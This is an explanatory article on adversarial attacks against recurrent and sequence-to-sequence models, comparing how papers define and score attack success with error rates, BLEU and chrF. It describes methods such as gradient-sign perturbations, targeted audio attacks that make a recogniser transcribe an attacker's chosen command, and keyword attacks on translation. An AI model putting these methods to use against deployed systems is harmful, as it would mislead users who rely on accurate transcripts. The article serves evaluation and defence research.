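# Adversarial inputs for recurrent networks with sequence outputs: how success is defined and measured

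## Recurrent networks and the classifier's definition

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model's output wrong. The term comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) changed photographs almost invisibly, and a network that had recognised the originals labelled every altered picture in one set an ostrich. Such a network is a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, so checking whether an attack on it worked only requires comparing two labels.

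Many models output a sequence rather than a single label. A speech recogniser produces a transcript, a translation system produces a sentence, and a language model predicts one word after another. In the mid-2010s, these models were usually recurrent neural networks. Anyone who attacks one has to define what counts as a wrong output, and the classifier's definition is little help because of how these networks produce their outputs.

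### How a recurrent network reads a sequence

A recurrent network takes its input one step at a time, for example one word of a sentence or one short slice of sound. From each step to the next it carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state. In the simple form that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used, the network computes at step $t$

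$$h_t = \tanh(W_{in}x_t + W h_{t-1} + b_h), \qquad y_t = W_{out}h_t + b_y .$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input, $h_t$ the hidden state and $y_t$ the output. Training sets the weights $W$ and the constants $b$, and the function tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The network uses the same weights at every step, so it can handle a sequence of any length. Since $h_{t-1}$ depends on all earlier inputs, the output can in principle depend on all of them too.

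In practice the plain network loses early inputs quickly. Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed out a side effect: a network that writes text while relying only on its own last few words has little chance to recover from a mistake. The common remedy is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which carries another vector besides the hidden state, the cell state $c_t$. Gates control it. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector element by element. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* uses this version (*Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014) writes it for several stacked layers):

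$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell state the network keeps, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new content $g_t$ it adds, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell state it passes to the hidden state. The network computes $f_t$, $i_t$, $o_t$ and $g_t$ from the current input and the previous hidden state. If the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate stays near 0, the cell state can hold a value almost unchanged for many steps. A change to one early word may therefore affect the output much later.

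An attacker wants to know which parts of the input to change, and the gradient gives that information: for each number in the input, it measures how fast the output moves when that number moves. The usual way to compute it, the chain rule, needs a computation without cycles, and a recurrent network has one. The way round this is to unfold the loop, that is, to write out one copy of the network per time step, all with the same weights. The cycle becomes a long chain. For a network with a single hidden unit, the effect of the first input on the third output is

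$$\frac{\partial y_3}{\partial x_1} = w_{out}\,(1-h_3^2)\,w\,(1-h_2^2)\,w\,(1-h_1^2)\,w_{in},$$

one factor for each link. Training uses the same unfolding to adjust the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input.

Papernot and colleagues tried this on a toy network that mapped one ten-step sequence of numbers to another, with outputs that depended on the input one or two steps earlier. To shift the output at steps 5 and 8, they made large changes to the input only at steps 4 and 6, where the gradients were high for the chosen outputs and low for the rest. They gave an example and left quantitative evaluation for later, so the experiment demonstrates little beyond the mechanism.

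The calculation needs the model's weights, so it is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model completely. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe outputs. Most outsiders are closer to this position, but Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that white-box tests still matter because they measure the worst case. A black-box attacker can train a substitute model and find inputs that fool it. Those inputs often fool the real target too, at least among classifiers.

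### From probabilities to a text

At each step, a language model of the kind Graves built assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of being the next word. To generate text, one draws a word according to these probabilities and feeds it back in as the next input.

Translation needs an output whose length differs from the input's. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, solved this with two LSTMs. An encoder reads the source sentence and compresses it into a vector of fixed size, 8,000 numbers in their model. A decoder starts from that vector and writes the translation word by word, each word conditioned on the ones before it, until it produces a special end-of-sentence symbol. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words:

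$$p(y_1,\dots,y_{T'} \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T'} p(y_t \mid v, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $v$ is the encoder's vector. The length $T'$ is part of what the model predicts, so an altered input can cut a translation short or make it run on.

Speech models often predict characters without using the ones they have already produced. The recogniser in *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014), for example, gives a probability for each character in every short slice of audio. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacked a version with 50 such slices, or frames, per second. People speak fewer than 50 letters a second, so the alphabet includes a blank symbol, and a two-step rule shortens the output by merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks. The frames "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" become "abb". Many frame sequences shorten to the same text, and CTC, the usual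 training loss for these models, takes this into account.

All three kinds of network produce probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding turns them into one text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol at each step, which is fast but can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose a decoder gives the first word "A" probability 0.6 and "B" 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after "A" but 0.9 after "B". Greedy decoding chooses "A" and ends with a sentence of probability 0.30, while the best sentence that starts with "B" has probability 0.36. Checking every sequence would find the most probable one, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with length.

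Beam search is a compromise that keeps a fixed number of partial sequences, extends each with every possible next symbol, and discards all but the most probable. The benefit depends on the system. Sutskever and colleagues' best translator scored 33.00 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, when it kept one candidate and 34.81 with twelve. Hannun and colleagues kept between 1,000 and 8,000 candidates and scored each with a separate language model, which turned the network's raw "bostin" into "boston".

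An attack targets the decoder as well as the network. Carlini and Wagner refined one version of their attack against greedy decoding and found that, under beam search, the same audio often produced text close to the target phrase but not identical to it. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) reports an attack on a recogniser that normally keeps 500 candidates but was switched to greedy decoding for the test. A success rate measured with greedy decoding may not hold for the system as people normally run it.

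### The smallest change that alters the label

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the classifier's definition as an optimisation problem. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and $l$ a wrong label. Find the change $r$ that

$$\text{minimises } \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad \text{such that } f(x+r)=l \text{ and every pixel of } x+r \text{ stays in } [0,1].$$

The symbol $\lVert r\rVert_2$ is the ordinary length of the vector $r$. This is a targeted attack because the attacker chooses the label. An untargeted attack only requires $f(x+r)\neq f(x)$, so any other label counts as success. Wiyatno and colleagues give a variant that sets a limit $\epsilon$ in advance and accepts any change to the input smaller than $\epsilon$ that flips the label.

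The direction of such changes is more remarkable than their size. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that spread left none.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and a very cheap attack. Their fast gradient sign method takes the gradient of the training loss $J$ with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, and moves every input number by the same small amount $\epsilon$:

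$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y$ for the correct label.

A classifier with three inputs can illustrate the fast gradient sign method. Suppose its weights are $w=(1,-2,3)$ and the input is $x=(0.5,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. The score is $0.5-0.8+0.6=0.3$, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.57 for the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is about $(-0.43,\,0.85,\,-1.28)$, so its signs are $(-1,+1,-1)$. Adding $\epsilon=0.1$ times these signs to $x$ gives $(0.4,\,0.5,\,0.1)$. The score is then $0.4-1.0+0.3=-0.3$, and the probability falls to 0.43, which is below 0.5, so the predicted label changes.

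The score moved by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes, here $0.1\times 6=0.6$. With 600 inputs and weights of average size 1, the same shift needs an $\epsilon$ of only 0.001. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is that many tiny changes add up to a large one when they all push the score the same way. Random noise mostly cancels out. On a simple classifier that separated the digits 3 and 7, the method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with $\epsilon=0.25$.

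### Why the definition fails for sequences

Recurrence itself is not the obstacle. Papernot and colleagues also attacked an LSTM that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and they flipped the label of every review in the training set by changing about 9 words in an average review of 71. The fast gradient sign method also works on recurrent networks if the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous. Sound is continuous, but words are discrete, so adding a small amount to a word does not produce another word.

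When the output is text instead of a label, the condition $f(x+r)\neq f(x)$ is too easy to satisfy, because it holds if a single character differs. If a small perturbation gave each character of a 100-character transcript an independent 1% chance of changing, at least one would change 63% of the time. Carlini and Wagner dismissed this kind of success in passing, since an attacker gains little when "test sentence" is transcribed with a misspelling.

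The label test is hardly usable for next-word prediction, even before an attack, because people do not write predictably enough for a wrong guess to count as a malfunction. On unaltered newspaper text, Graves's word-level networks, which were competitive language models for their day, gave the highest probability to a wrong word 76 to 78% of the time.

Translation adds the problem that a sentence has many correct versions. In one of Sutskever and colleagues' examples, the human translator wrote "déclare" where the network wrote "affirme", and the rest of the sentence was also worded differently, with much the same meaning. An attack that only changes one good translation into another does no damage, yet it meets the untargeted condition. *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (2024) addresses this for single words. The attack tries to remove the correct translation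 of a chosen word from the output, and a bilingual dictionary is used to check that no other accepted translation of that word remains. This check can't be applied to whole sentences, because no dictionary lists all their correct translations.

Output errors also vary in severity, but a test that checks only whether the output is different scores them all the same. A reader can easily understand "bostin". It takes more effort to recover "are there any tickets for the game" from "arther n tickets for the game", another raw output of Hannun and colleagues' network. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports an attack that made the speech model Whisper transcribe a Portuguese sentence about a train running ten minutes late as a fluent subtitle credit thanking the viewer for watching. That transcript is the most dangerous of the three because nothing in it looks like an error.

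Whisper is a transformer, a network that uses attention to relate all positions of a sequence to one another. Transformers have replaced recurrent networks across language processing and in most speech recognition, though *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) still lists some recurrent decoders. The problem of defining success remained. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that success is harder to define for free-form text than it was for labels. *GhostPrefix* (2026), an attack on speech models, uses one success rule for inserting an opening phrase and another for dictating the whole transcript.

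The classifier's definition also limits the size of the change, which for images normally keeps the correct label correct and the difference invisible to a person. In text, even a small change can alter the meaning and be noticed. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, give the example of changing one word to turn "he's very adversarial" into "he's very friendly", after which a good translator ought to change its output too. They also note that a reader can generally spot even one altered character.

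Papernot and colleagues had proposed replacing the label with a desired output sequence and a tolerance, but Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *RNN-Test*, still found no standard for recognising an adversarial input when the output has no class label. A replacement for the classifier's definition must cover what changed in the output (any symbol, a particular word or the entire text) and how bad the change is, on a scale that separates "bostin" from the subtitle credit. It must also cover whether the correct output changed along with the input, and whether a person would notice that the input had been altered.

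## What can count as success for an output sequence

Suppose someone says "turn off the kitchen light" to a voice assistant, and its speech recogniser transcribes the recording correctly. An attacker then alters the recording, and the transcript changes. It might become "turn of the kitchen light", a slip that a reader would hardly notice, or "turn on the kitchen light", which reverses the request. It might become "please switch off the kitchen lamp", which doesn't match the speaker's words but would still lead the assistant to do what the speaker wanted. It might also be empty, in which case the assistant would do nothing.

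The success criterion, the rule that separates a successful attack from a failed one, determines which of these four transcripts make the altered recording an adversarial input. Researchers have used at least eight such criteria for sequence outputs, and each transcript counts as a success under some of them and a failure under others.

### Any difference from the original output

The weakest rule is the same condition used for classifiers. If $f(x)$ is the text that the whole system, including the decoder, produces for input $x$, an altered input $x'$ succeeds when $f(x')\neq f(x)$, and all four transcripts meet this condition.

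Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) attacked summarisation and translation networks in *Seq2Sick*. They did not use the rule that any change in the output counts as success, because they considered it trivial. They report that an earlier method, HotFlip, could already satisfy it for 98.8% of translations and 76.2% of summaries by changing one word of the input. The only word that changes in the output may be "the" or "a".

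Another weakness is that the rule compares the new output with the system's old output, not with the reference (the human-made correct version). A long output often contains mistakes before anyone attacks the system. For example, a spelling corrector that Guo and colleagues tested left "yur" uncorrected in an unaltered sentence. If an altered input led it to write "your", the attack would count as successful even though the output had improved. Work on classifiers has the same ambiguity. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that some papers require the original label to be correct, while others require only that the label change.

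Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) still apply the rule in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, to large language models that classify texts by emotion. They point out that such a model may answer "Happy" even when "Happy" is not one of the available labels. If it answered "Joy" for the original text and "Happy" for the altered one, the attack would count as a success.

### Closeness to a chosen output

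The target and tolerance that Papernot and colleagues proposed in place of the label have an exact form. The attacker chooses an output sequence $y^*$ and looks for the change $z$ that

$$\text{minimises } \lVert z\rVert \quad \text{such that } \lVert f(x+z)-y^*\rVert < \Delta .$$

The double bars stand for any suitable measure of size, and $\Delta$ is the largest error the attacker will accept.

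To approach the target, they collect the gradients in a table, the Jacobian, with one entry for each pair of input step and output step, and look for inputs that change the chosen output but have little effect on the others. If raising an input number by 1 raises the chosen output by 0.8 and changes every other output by at most 0.05, then raising that input by 0.5 should raise the chosen output by about 0.4 and change the others by at most 0.025. They choose the direction of the change by multiplying the sign of the derivative by the sign of the target value. Taken literally, this rule pushes an output of 2 upwards even if the target is 1, so it would be safer to replace the sign of the target with the sign of the target minus the current output.

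They attacked the toy network from the previous section this way. They had trained it on 100 randomly generated pairs of sequences, with five numbers per input step and three per output step. To alter one number at each of two output steps, they made large changes to only two of the 50 input numbers.

The paper gives no value of $\Delta$ for this single example and does not report how often the method reaches a target. The example makes it plausible that an attacker can change chosen steps of an output. The definition requires the output to be within a stated tolerance of a whole chosen sequence, and the paper does not test whether an attacker can achieve this.

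The definition also depends on the outputs being numbers. If the target is 0.50, then 0.52 is closer than 0.90, but words have no such scale. A network stores each word as a position in a vocabulary list, and the distance between two positions depends only on how someone ordered the list. The size of a change in probability doesn't show how much the text changes either. If the network gives "off" a probability of 0.51 and "on" 0.49, moving 0.02 from "off" to "on" reverses the request, whereas raising "off" from 0.51 to 0.99 leaves the text unchanged. Networks also represent words as vectors, called embeddings, and the distances between these can be measured, but Cheng and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that words with nearby vectors have similar meanings. Subtracting one sequence from another also requires them to be the same length, and the four transcripts have five, five,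 six and no words.

Papernot and colleagues suggested comparing inputs by counting the steps that differ. One can count differing words in outputs the same way, but a single extra word can greatly inflate the count. For example, "please turn off the kitchen light" differs from the original request at every position because "please" shifts all the other words. Usually, one instead counts the fewest word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Dividing this count by the number of words in the text one compares with gives the word error rate, which normally measures distance from a reference but can also measure distance from an attacker's target.

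*Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2019) defines success by the word error rate against the target phrase, with two levels of strictness. A "fully targeted" attack succeeds if that error rate is 0%, and a "partially targeted" one if it is below 50%. The success rate was above 90% in most settings under the looser rule and much lower under the strict one. Each figure is an average over only ten utterances, but a looser rule is expected to give a higher success rate.

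With a tolerance of 50%, an attack can count as successful before the input has been changed. If the attacker wants "turn on the kitchen light", the correct transcript already differs from the target by one word in five. The unaltered recording passes, and so does "turn of the kitchen light", although neither would switch the light on. A tolerance only makes sense when the target is far from the original output, and even then the one wrong word may be the word that mattered. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (2018) reports transcripts that were on average 1.0 word away from their targets on one recogniser and 1.83 on another, and some of the targets were only two words long.

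### Exact phrases, keywords and forbidden words

Carlini and Wagner counted their attack on speech recognition as a success only if $f(x')=y^*$, with no misspellings or extra characters. Of the four transcripts, only "turn on the kitchen light" qualifies for an attacker who wants the light on.

Exact match is demanding and easy to check, but whether an output counts as a success depends entirely on which phrase the attacker chose. Carlini and Wagner also used silence as a target, to hide speech from the recogniser. An empty transcript is a complete success for an attacker who wants a spoken request ignored, even though it would be a failure if the target were a command to turn on a light.

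Cheng and colleagues defined a keyword attack for attackers who don't need a whole phrase. It succeeds if every word in a chosen set appears somewhere in the output. In their example, a German translation describes a policeman helping protesters, and replacing "hilft" (helps) with "verhaftet" (arrests) is enough to change the meaning.

The keyword rule can go wrong because it leaves the rest of the output free. "Do not turn on the kitchen light" contains the keyword "on", just as "turn on the kitchen light" does, though the two commands have opposite meanings. In one of Cheng and colleagues' successes, with the keywords "police" and "arrest", the summary "north korea enters fourth winter of food shortages" became "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages". It contains both keywords, but a reader would take it for a malfunction, not news of an arrest. An attacker who chose "lamp"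 as the keyword could also claim the harmless paraphrase as a success.

Cheng and colleagues' other criterion is untargeted. In words, they require that the new output share no word with the original one. Their formula asks for less. If $y_t$ is the word at position $t$ of the original output, $y'_t$ the word at the same position of the new one, and $M$ the length of the original, success means

$$y'_t \neq y_t \quad \text{for every } t=1,\dots,M .$$

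One of their listed successes turns the summary "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" into "a vision for the world". Both summaries contain "a", "the" and "world", but at different positions.

This appears to be the strictest untargeted rule, but it gives the wrong result for both alternative outputs in the kitchen example. Comparing the request with the paraphrase position by position pairs "turn" with "please", "off" with "switch", "the" with "off", "kitchen" with "the", and "light" with "kitchen". No position matches, so the harmless paraphrase counts as a complete success, even though it reuses three of the five original words. "Turn on the kitchen light" reverses the meaning but counts as a failure, because four words stay in place. Cheng and colleagues' verbal description of the rule is stricter and allows no shared word anywhere. Enforcing that version would correctly reject the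 paraphrase but would still wrongly reject the reversal.

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) defines success without the original output or target that all the rules so far require. It adapts fuzzing, a software testing method that feeds a program many randomly modified inputs and watches for failures. One of the models tested was a two-layer LSTM trained to continue an opening string with Shakespeare-like text, character by character. An input succeeded if the continuation contained a blacklisted word or, under a second rule, if it repeated the same word too many times in a row.

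Such rules suit free text generation, where no correct continuation exists. But a language model that samples words at random can continue the same opening differently each time, so a forbidden word might appear by chance. (If any difference in output counted as success, such a model would "fail" without any attack.) Odena and Goodfellow therefore reset the random number generator to the same starting point before every continuation.

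The search deleted, added or substituted one random character at a time. It kept a modified string for further changes if it brought the LSTM's hidden state to a region that earlier strings had not reached. In 24 hours, this search produced six of the ten blacklisted words, while plain random search produced one. Both methods found repeated words. Each method was run once, so the difference is only suggestive.

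A blacklist catches only faults that someone thought of in advance. If the blacklist contained only swear words, none of the four kitchen transcripts would count as a success, including the one that reverses the request.

### A fall in quality

A rule can also use a score. Let $Q(f(x),y)$ be the quality of an output measured against the reference $y$. Guo and colleagues, in their testing tool RNN-Test, counted an altered input to a spelling corrector or a speech recogniser as successful if it made performance worse:

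$$Q(f(x'),y) < Q(f(x),y).$$

This rule deals with the "yur" problem, since an output that improves no longer counts as a success. If the original output was perfect, however, any change worsens an exact score such as the word error rate. The rule is then no stricter than requiring any difference, and all four kitchen transcripts pass again.

Random changes also often count as successes under this rule. When Guo and colleagues added random noise to 20 recordings, it counted as a success in about 41% of cases, even though the recogniser's average error score improved slightly, from 5.50 to 5.35. Some transcripts got a little better and others a little worse, but the rule counts only those that got worse. A success rate under this rule therefore means little without the rate for random changes as a comparison.

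The obvious remedy is to require a large fall. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for a single piece of quiet noise that would spoil the transcript of almost any recording. They wanted transcripts from which nobody could work out the original, so they counted a success only if

$$\frac{\text{character edits between } f(x) \text{ and } f(x+v)}{\text{length of } f(x)} > 0.5,$$

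where $v$ is the noise. The fraction is the character error rate, the same idea as the word error rate with characters in place of words. As in the rule of any difference, the comparison is with the original transcript and not with a human reference.

At one loudness setting, the noise succeeded on 89% of recordings that were not used to make it. On a second recogniser with a different architecture, the same noise succeeded on only 42%, but it still changed the transcripts by an average of 47% of their length. The 42% success rate alone is a poor guide to how much text the noise disturbed.

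The number of changed characters is also a poor guide to whether people can understand the result. Changing the 26-character transcript to "Turn on the kitchen light" takes two edits, far below the threshold. The harmless paraphrase takes 17 edits, or 65% of the transcript's length, and counts as a success although it is easy to understand.

The choice of threshold can also decide which attack looks stronger. Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARTA*, show this for models that receive a question about a picture and mark the region that answers it. The output is a region rather than text, but the issue is the same. Their attack rewords the question, and it succeeds if the rewording is a valid paraphrase and the overlap with the correct region falls by at least a set percentage. Against one model, SPARTA had a higher success rate than a rival method, PAIR, at the 5% threshold (32.3%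 to 26.8%) and at the 10% threshold (26.9% to 23.2%). Averaged over all thresholds, PAIR was slightly ahead (14.6% to 14.0%).

Wang and colleagues use graded measures instead of a threshold where they can. When a model gives a text several labels, they measure the share of the original labels that disappear. If an attack changes "joy, surprise, love" to "joy", it scores two thirds. If it adds "anger" to the three original labels, it scores zero, even though the output has changed. For translations, they report the relative fall in two overlap scores. A graded measure keeps information that a yes-or-no rule discards, but its usefulness is limited by the quality of the score it is based on.

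### The kitchen transcripts under all eight rules

The table assumes the original transcript was correct. In the targeted rows, the attacker wants "turn on the kitchen light", and the keyword is "on".

| Success criterion | "turn of the kitchen light" | "turn on the kitchen light" | "please switch off the kitchen lamp" | Empty transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference from the original output | yes | yes | yes | yes |
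| Word error rate below 50% against the target | yes | yes | no | no |
| Exact match with the target | no | yes | no | no |
| Keyword present | no | yes | no | no |
| No shared word at any position | no | no | yes | yes |
| Forbidden word present (swear words) | no | no | no | no |
| Any rise in word error rate | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Character error rate above 50% | no | no | yes | yes |

The householder would presumably want a rule that counts the reversed request and the ignored one as successful attacks, but not the misspelling or the paraphrase. No rule in the table does this. The two untargeted rules that require a large change both miss the reversal and count the paraphrase, because they measure how much of the text changed, and the harmful change here is a single short word. Exact match and the keyword rule catch the reversal, but only because the attacker specified it beforehand.

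### Security and testing

Researchers also disagree about whether untargeted success is worth counting. Carlini and Wagner made their remark about the misspelt "test sentense" to explain why they found untargeted attacks on speech recognisers usually uninteresting. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022) repeats the view that attacks which only cause transcription errors are less concerning than targeted ones.

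Software testers instead define success by comparing speech recognisers. *CrossASR++* (2021) describes a tool that turns a written sentence into artificial speech and gives the audio to several recognisers. If the recogniser under test gets the sentence wrong and at least one of the others gets it right, the tool records a failed test case. The second condition shows that the audio was intelligible and the error avoidable. *ASDF* (2023), a related tool, discards a sentence that no recogniser transcribes correctly, because the fault may then lie in the audio.

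For a tester, "turn of the kitchen light" is a good find because it exposes a weakness that a competitor's product does not have, and a developer can work on it. The paraphrase would be a good find too, since a recogniser is supposed to write down the exact words people say. The tester does not consider how much harm either error could do.

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 paper explains why the two camps misunderstand each other. Carlini and two of his co-authors, Papernot and Goodfellow, had each helped to propose one of the criteria above. The paper distinguishes several reasons for studying adversarial inputs. One is security, where the evaluation should reflect what a real attacker may want. A maker of malware, for instance, wants a detector to pass a malicious program as harmless and gains nothing if it flags a harmless one as malicious. Another is to learn how a system behaves in the worst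 case, whether or not anyone means harm. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas a deliberate search may find it. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the reason for a study should shape how one evaluates it.

On this reading, Carlini and Wagner were right about the misspelling as a security matter, and testers are still right to record it as a quality fault. Either side would be mistaken to use the other's numbers. CrossASR++ collected 1,574 failed test cases, and 2,334 when a language model helped choose sentences likely to fail. These are counts of faults, and an attacker may not be able to use any of them.

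Untargeted attacks can still matter for security. Neekhara and colleagues' noise has no target phrase, but an attacker who wants dictation or voice control to stop working doesn't need one. The objection to "sentense" applies to small errors, but an untargeted attack can cause very large ones.

A defence against targeted attacks needs both kinds of measurement. The 2022 defence paper therefore computes two word error rates for each attacked recording, one against the attacker's phrase, which should be high, and one against what the speaker really said, which should be low. Suppose a defence turns the attacker's "turn on the kitchen light" into an empty transcript. Both error rates are then 100%, so the attack has failed, but the system has also missed everything the speaker said.

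## Error rates and overlap scores as measures of success

As a formula, the word error rate (WER) of an output with $S$ substituted, $D$ deleted and $I$ inserted words, compared with a text of $N$ words, is

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

For the character error rate, spaces count as characters.

Word error rate (WER) does not measure how much an error changes the meaning. The request "turn off the kitchen light" has five words and 26 characters. Writing "of" for "off" substitutes one word, so the WER is 1/5, or 20%. It also deletes one character, so the character error rate is 1/26, or 4%. Writing "on" for "off" reverses the request, but the WER is still 20%, and the character error rate rises only to 2/26, or 8%. The harmless paraphrase "please switch off the kitchen lamp" inserts one word and replaces two, so its WER is 3/5, or 60%, three times that of the reversal. An empty transcript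 has five deletions, so its WER is 100%.

### BLEU and chrF

Translation researchers usually count what two texts share instead of how they differ. The best-known score is BLEU, which became the standard because it is fast and reproducible, according to *Nsanku* (2026), a test of language models on Ghanaian languages. Let $p_n$ be the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, where each sequence counts at most as often as the reference contains it. If the output has $c$ words and the reference $r$,

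$$\text{BLEU}=\min\!\big(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\big)\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},$$

usually multiplied by 100. The first factor, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of short outputs. "Turn off the kitchen" contains nothing wrong, so all four shares are 1, but the penalty $e^{1-5/4}$ reduces its score to 78.

For "turn on the kitchen light", four of the five words match, two of the four word pairs ("the kitchen" and "kitchen light"), and one of the three triples. Neither of the two four-word sequences matches, because both contain the wrong word, so the product is zero and so is BLEU. The score depends heavily on where the error falls. "Burn off the kitchen light" also has one wrong word, but the sequence "off the kitchen light" still matches, and the score is 67.

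The misspelling, the paraphrase and the empty transcript all score zero too. To avoid such zeros, many programs use smoothing, which replaces a missing match with a small positive number. A common version counts half a match for the first sequence length that has none. For the reversed request this makes $p_4=0.5/2=0.25$, and

$$\text{BLEU}=(0.8\times0.5\times0.333\times0.25)^{1/4}=0.43 .$$

The score chrF compares character sequences, so a misspelt word still earns partial credit. *Nsanku* reports it next to BLEU because it suits languages whose words take many forms. For each length from one to six characters, a program calculates what share of the output's sequences occur in the reference (precision) and what share of the reference's sequences occur in the output (recall). It then averages each over the six lengths to get $P$ and $R$, and combines them:

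$$\text{chrF}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}, \qquad \text{usually with } \beta=2,$$

which gives recall more weight than precision. The usual settings ignore spaces. The misspelt transcript then has 19 three-character sequences, and 18 of them occur among the reference's 20; the exception is "oft". Over all six lengths, $P$ is 0.902 and $R$ is 0.855, so chrF is 86 on a scale of 100. For the reversal the averages are 0.801 and 0.760, and chrF is 77.

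| Output | WER | Character error rate | BLEU, unsmoothed | BLEU, smoothed | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "turn of the kitchen light" | 20% | 4% | 0 | 43 | 86 |
| "turn on the kitchen light" | 20% | 8% | 0 | 43 | 77 |
| "please switch off the kitchen lamp" | 60% | 65% | 0 | 30 | 57 |
| Empty transcript | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The character-based scores, unlike the word-based ones, distinguish the misspelling from the reversal, but only because "of" happens to share one more letter with "off" than "on" does. All the scores that distinguish the paraphrase from the reversal rate the paraphrase as worse.

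### Choices that change the number

A paper that reports "BLEU" or "WER" has made several further choices, and some of them matter more than the attack.

Scores also depend on how sentences are averaged. If a test set contains the reversed request and a ten-word sentence that the system got exactly right, the two unsmoothed BLEU scores average 50, and the smoothed scores average 71. Corpus BLEU instead pools the matches from all sentences before calculating the shares, here 14/15, 11/13, 9/11 and 7/9, and gives 84. WER changes too, since the two sentences' rates average 10%, but pooling them gives one error in 15 words, or 7%.

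Capital letters and punctuation can affect the score as much. If a recogniser writes "Turn off the kitchen light." and the reference has neither the capital nor the full stop, a program that compares the raw text counts two of the five words as wrong. This gives a WER of 40%, twice that of the reversed request. Most evaluations therefore normalise both texts first, but not all in the same way. *TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023), which presents an attack on translation models, used case-sensitive BLEU, while *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) used case-insensitive BLEU.

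WER can also exceed 100%, because insertions have no upper limit. If someone says "yes" and the transcript is "yes it is", the WER is 200%. Such values can distort an average. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) attacked systems that remove noise from recordings, to make the cleaned recording contain a different sentence chosen by the attacker. They transcribed the results with five versions of the speech model Whisper and averaged the WER against the chosen sentence, so a low value meant success. The average was 2% with no limit on the added noise and 137% with the strictest limit on its audibility.

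In one of their intermediate settings, the mean error rate was 15% with a standard deviation of 90 percentage points. Error rates can't be negative, so a standard deviation that large with a mean that low requires at least one result above 500%. Most of the 15% must come from a few very bad transcripts. The typical attack probably worked better than the mean suggests, so a median would have been more informative.

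Attack papers also differ in how they express a fall in the score. The relative decrease in a score $Q$ is

$$\text{RD}=\frac{Q_{\text{before}}-Q_{\text{after}}}{Q_{\text{before}}} .$$

Sadrizadeh and colleagues chose the relative decrease in BLEU for TransFool so that results would be comparable across models and datasets. This is a good reason, since a loss of ten BLEU points means more for a system that starts at 20 than for one that starts at 40. But the ratio exaggerates changes in translations that were already bad. A fall from 4 to 2 is a relative decrease of 50%, although neither translation is likely to be useful.

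*A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* uses the same name, relative decrease, for a different quantity. It divides the relative drop in BLEU by how much the attack changed the input, measured as one minus the character-level BLEU between the original and altered source sentences. An attack that halves BLEU and leaves the inputs 80% similar scores 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. An attack that lowers BLEU by only 10% but leaves the inputs 98% similar scores 0.1/0.02, or 5. Because this formula measures an attack's efficiency rather than its damage, values from the two formulas should not appear in the same table.

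Finally, the score depends on the text the output is compared with. TransFool's evaluation uses a human translation. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev, 2023) compares each new translation with the one the model produced before the attack. In one of its examples, the attack splits "gallon" into "gall on" in "Cars get many more miles to the gallon", and only the verb changes in the Russian output, from "drive" to "receive". If the full stop counts as a word, unsmoothed BLEU against the model's earlier output falls from 100 to 71. Against the human translation, it is zero both before and after the attack, so the relative decrease is undefined.

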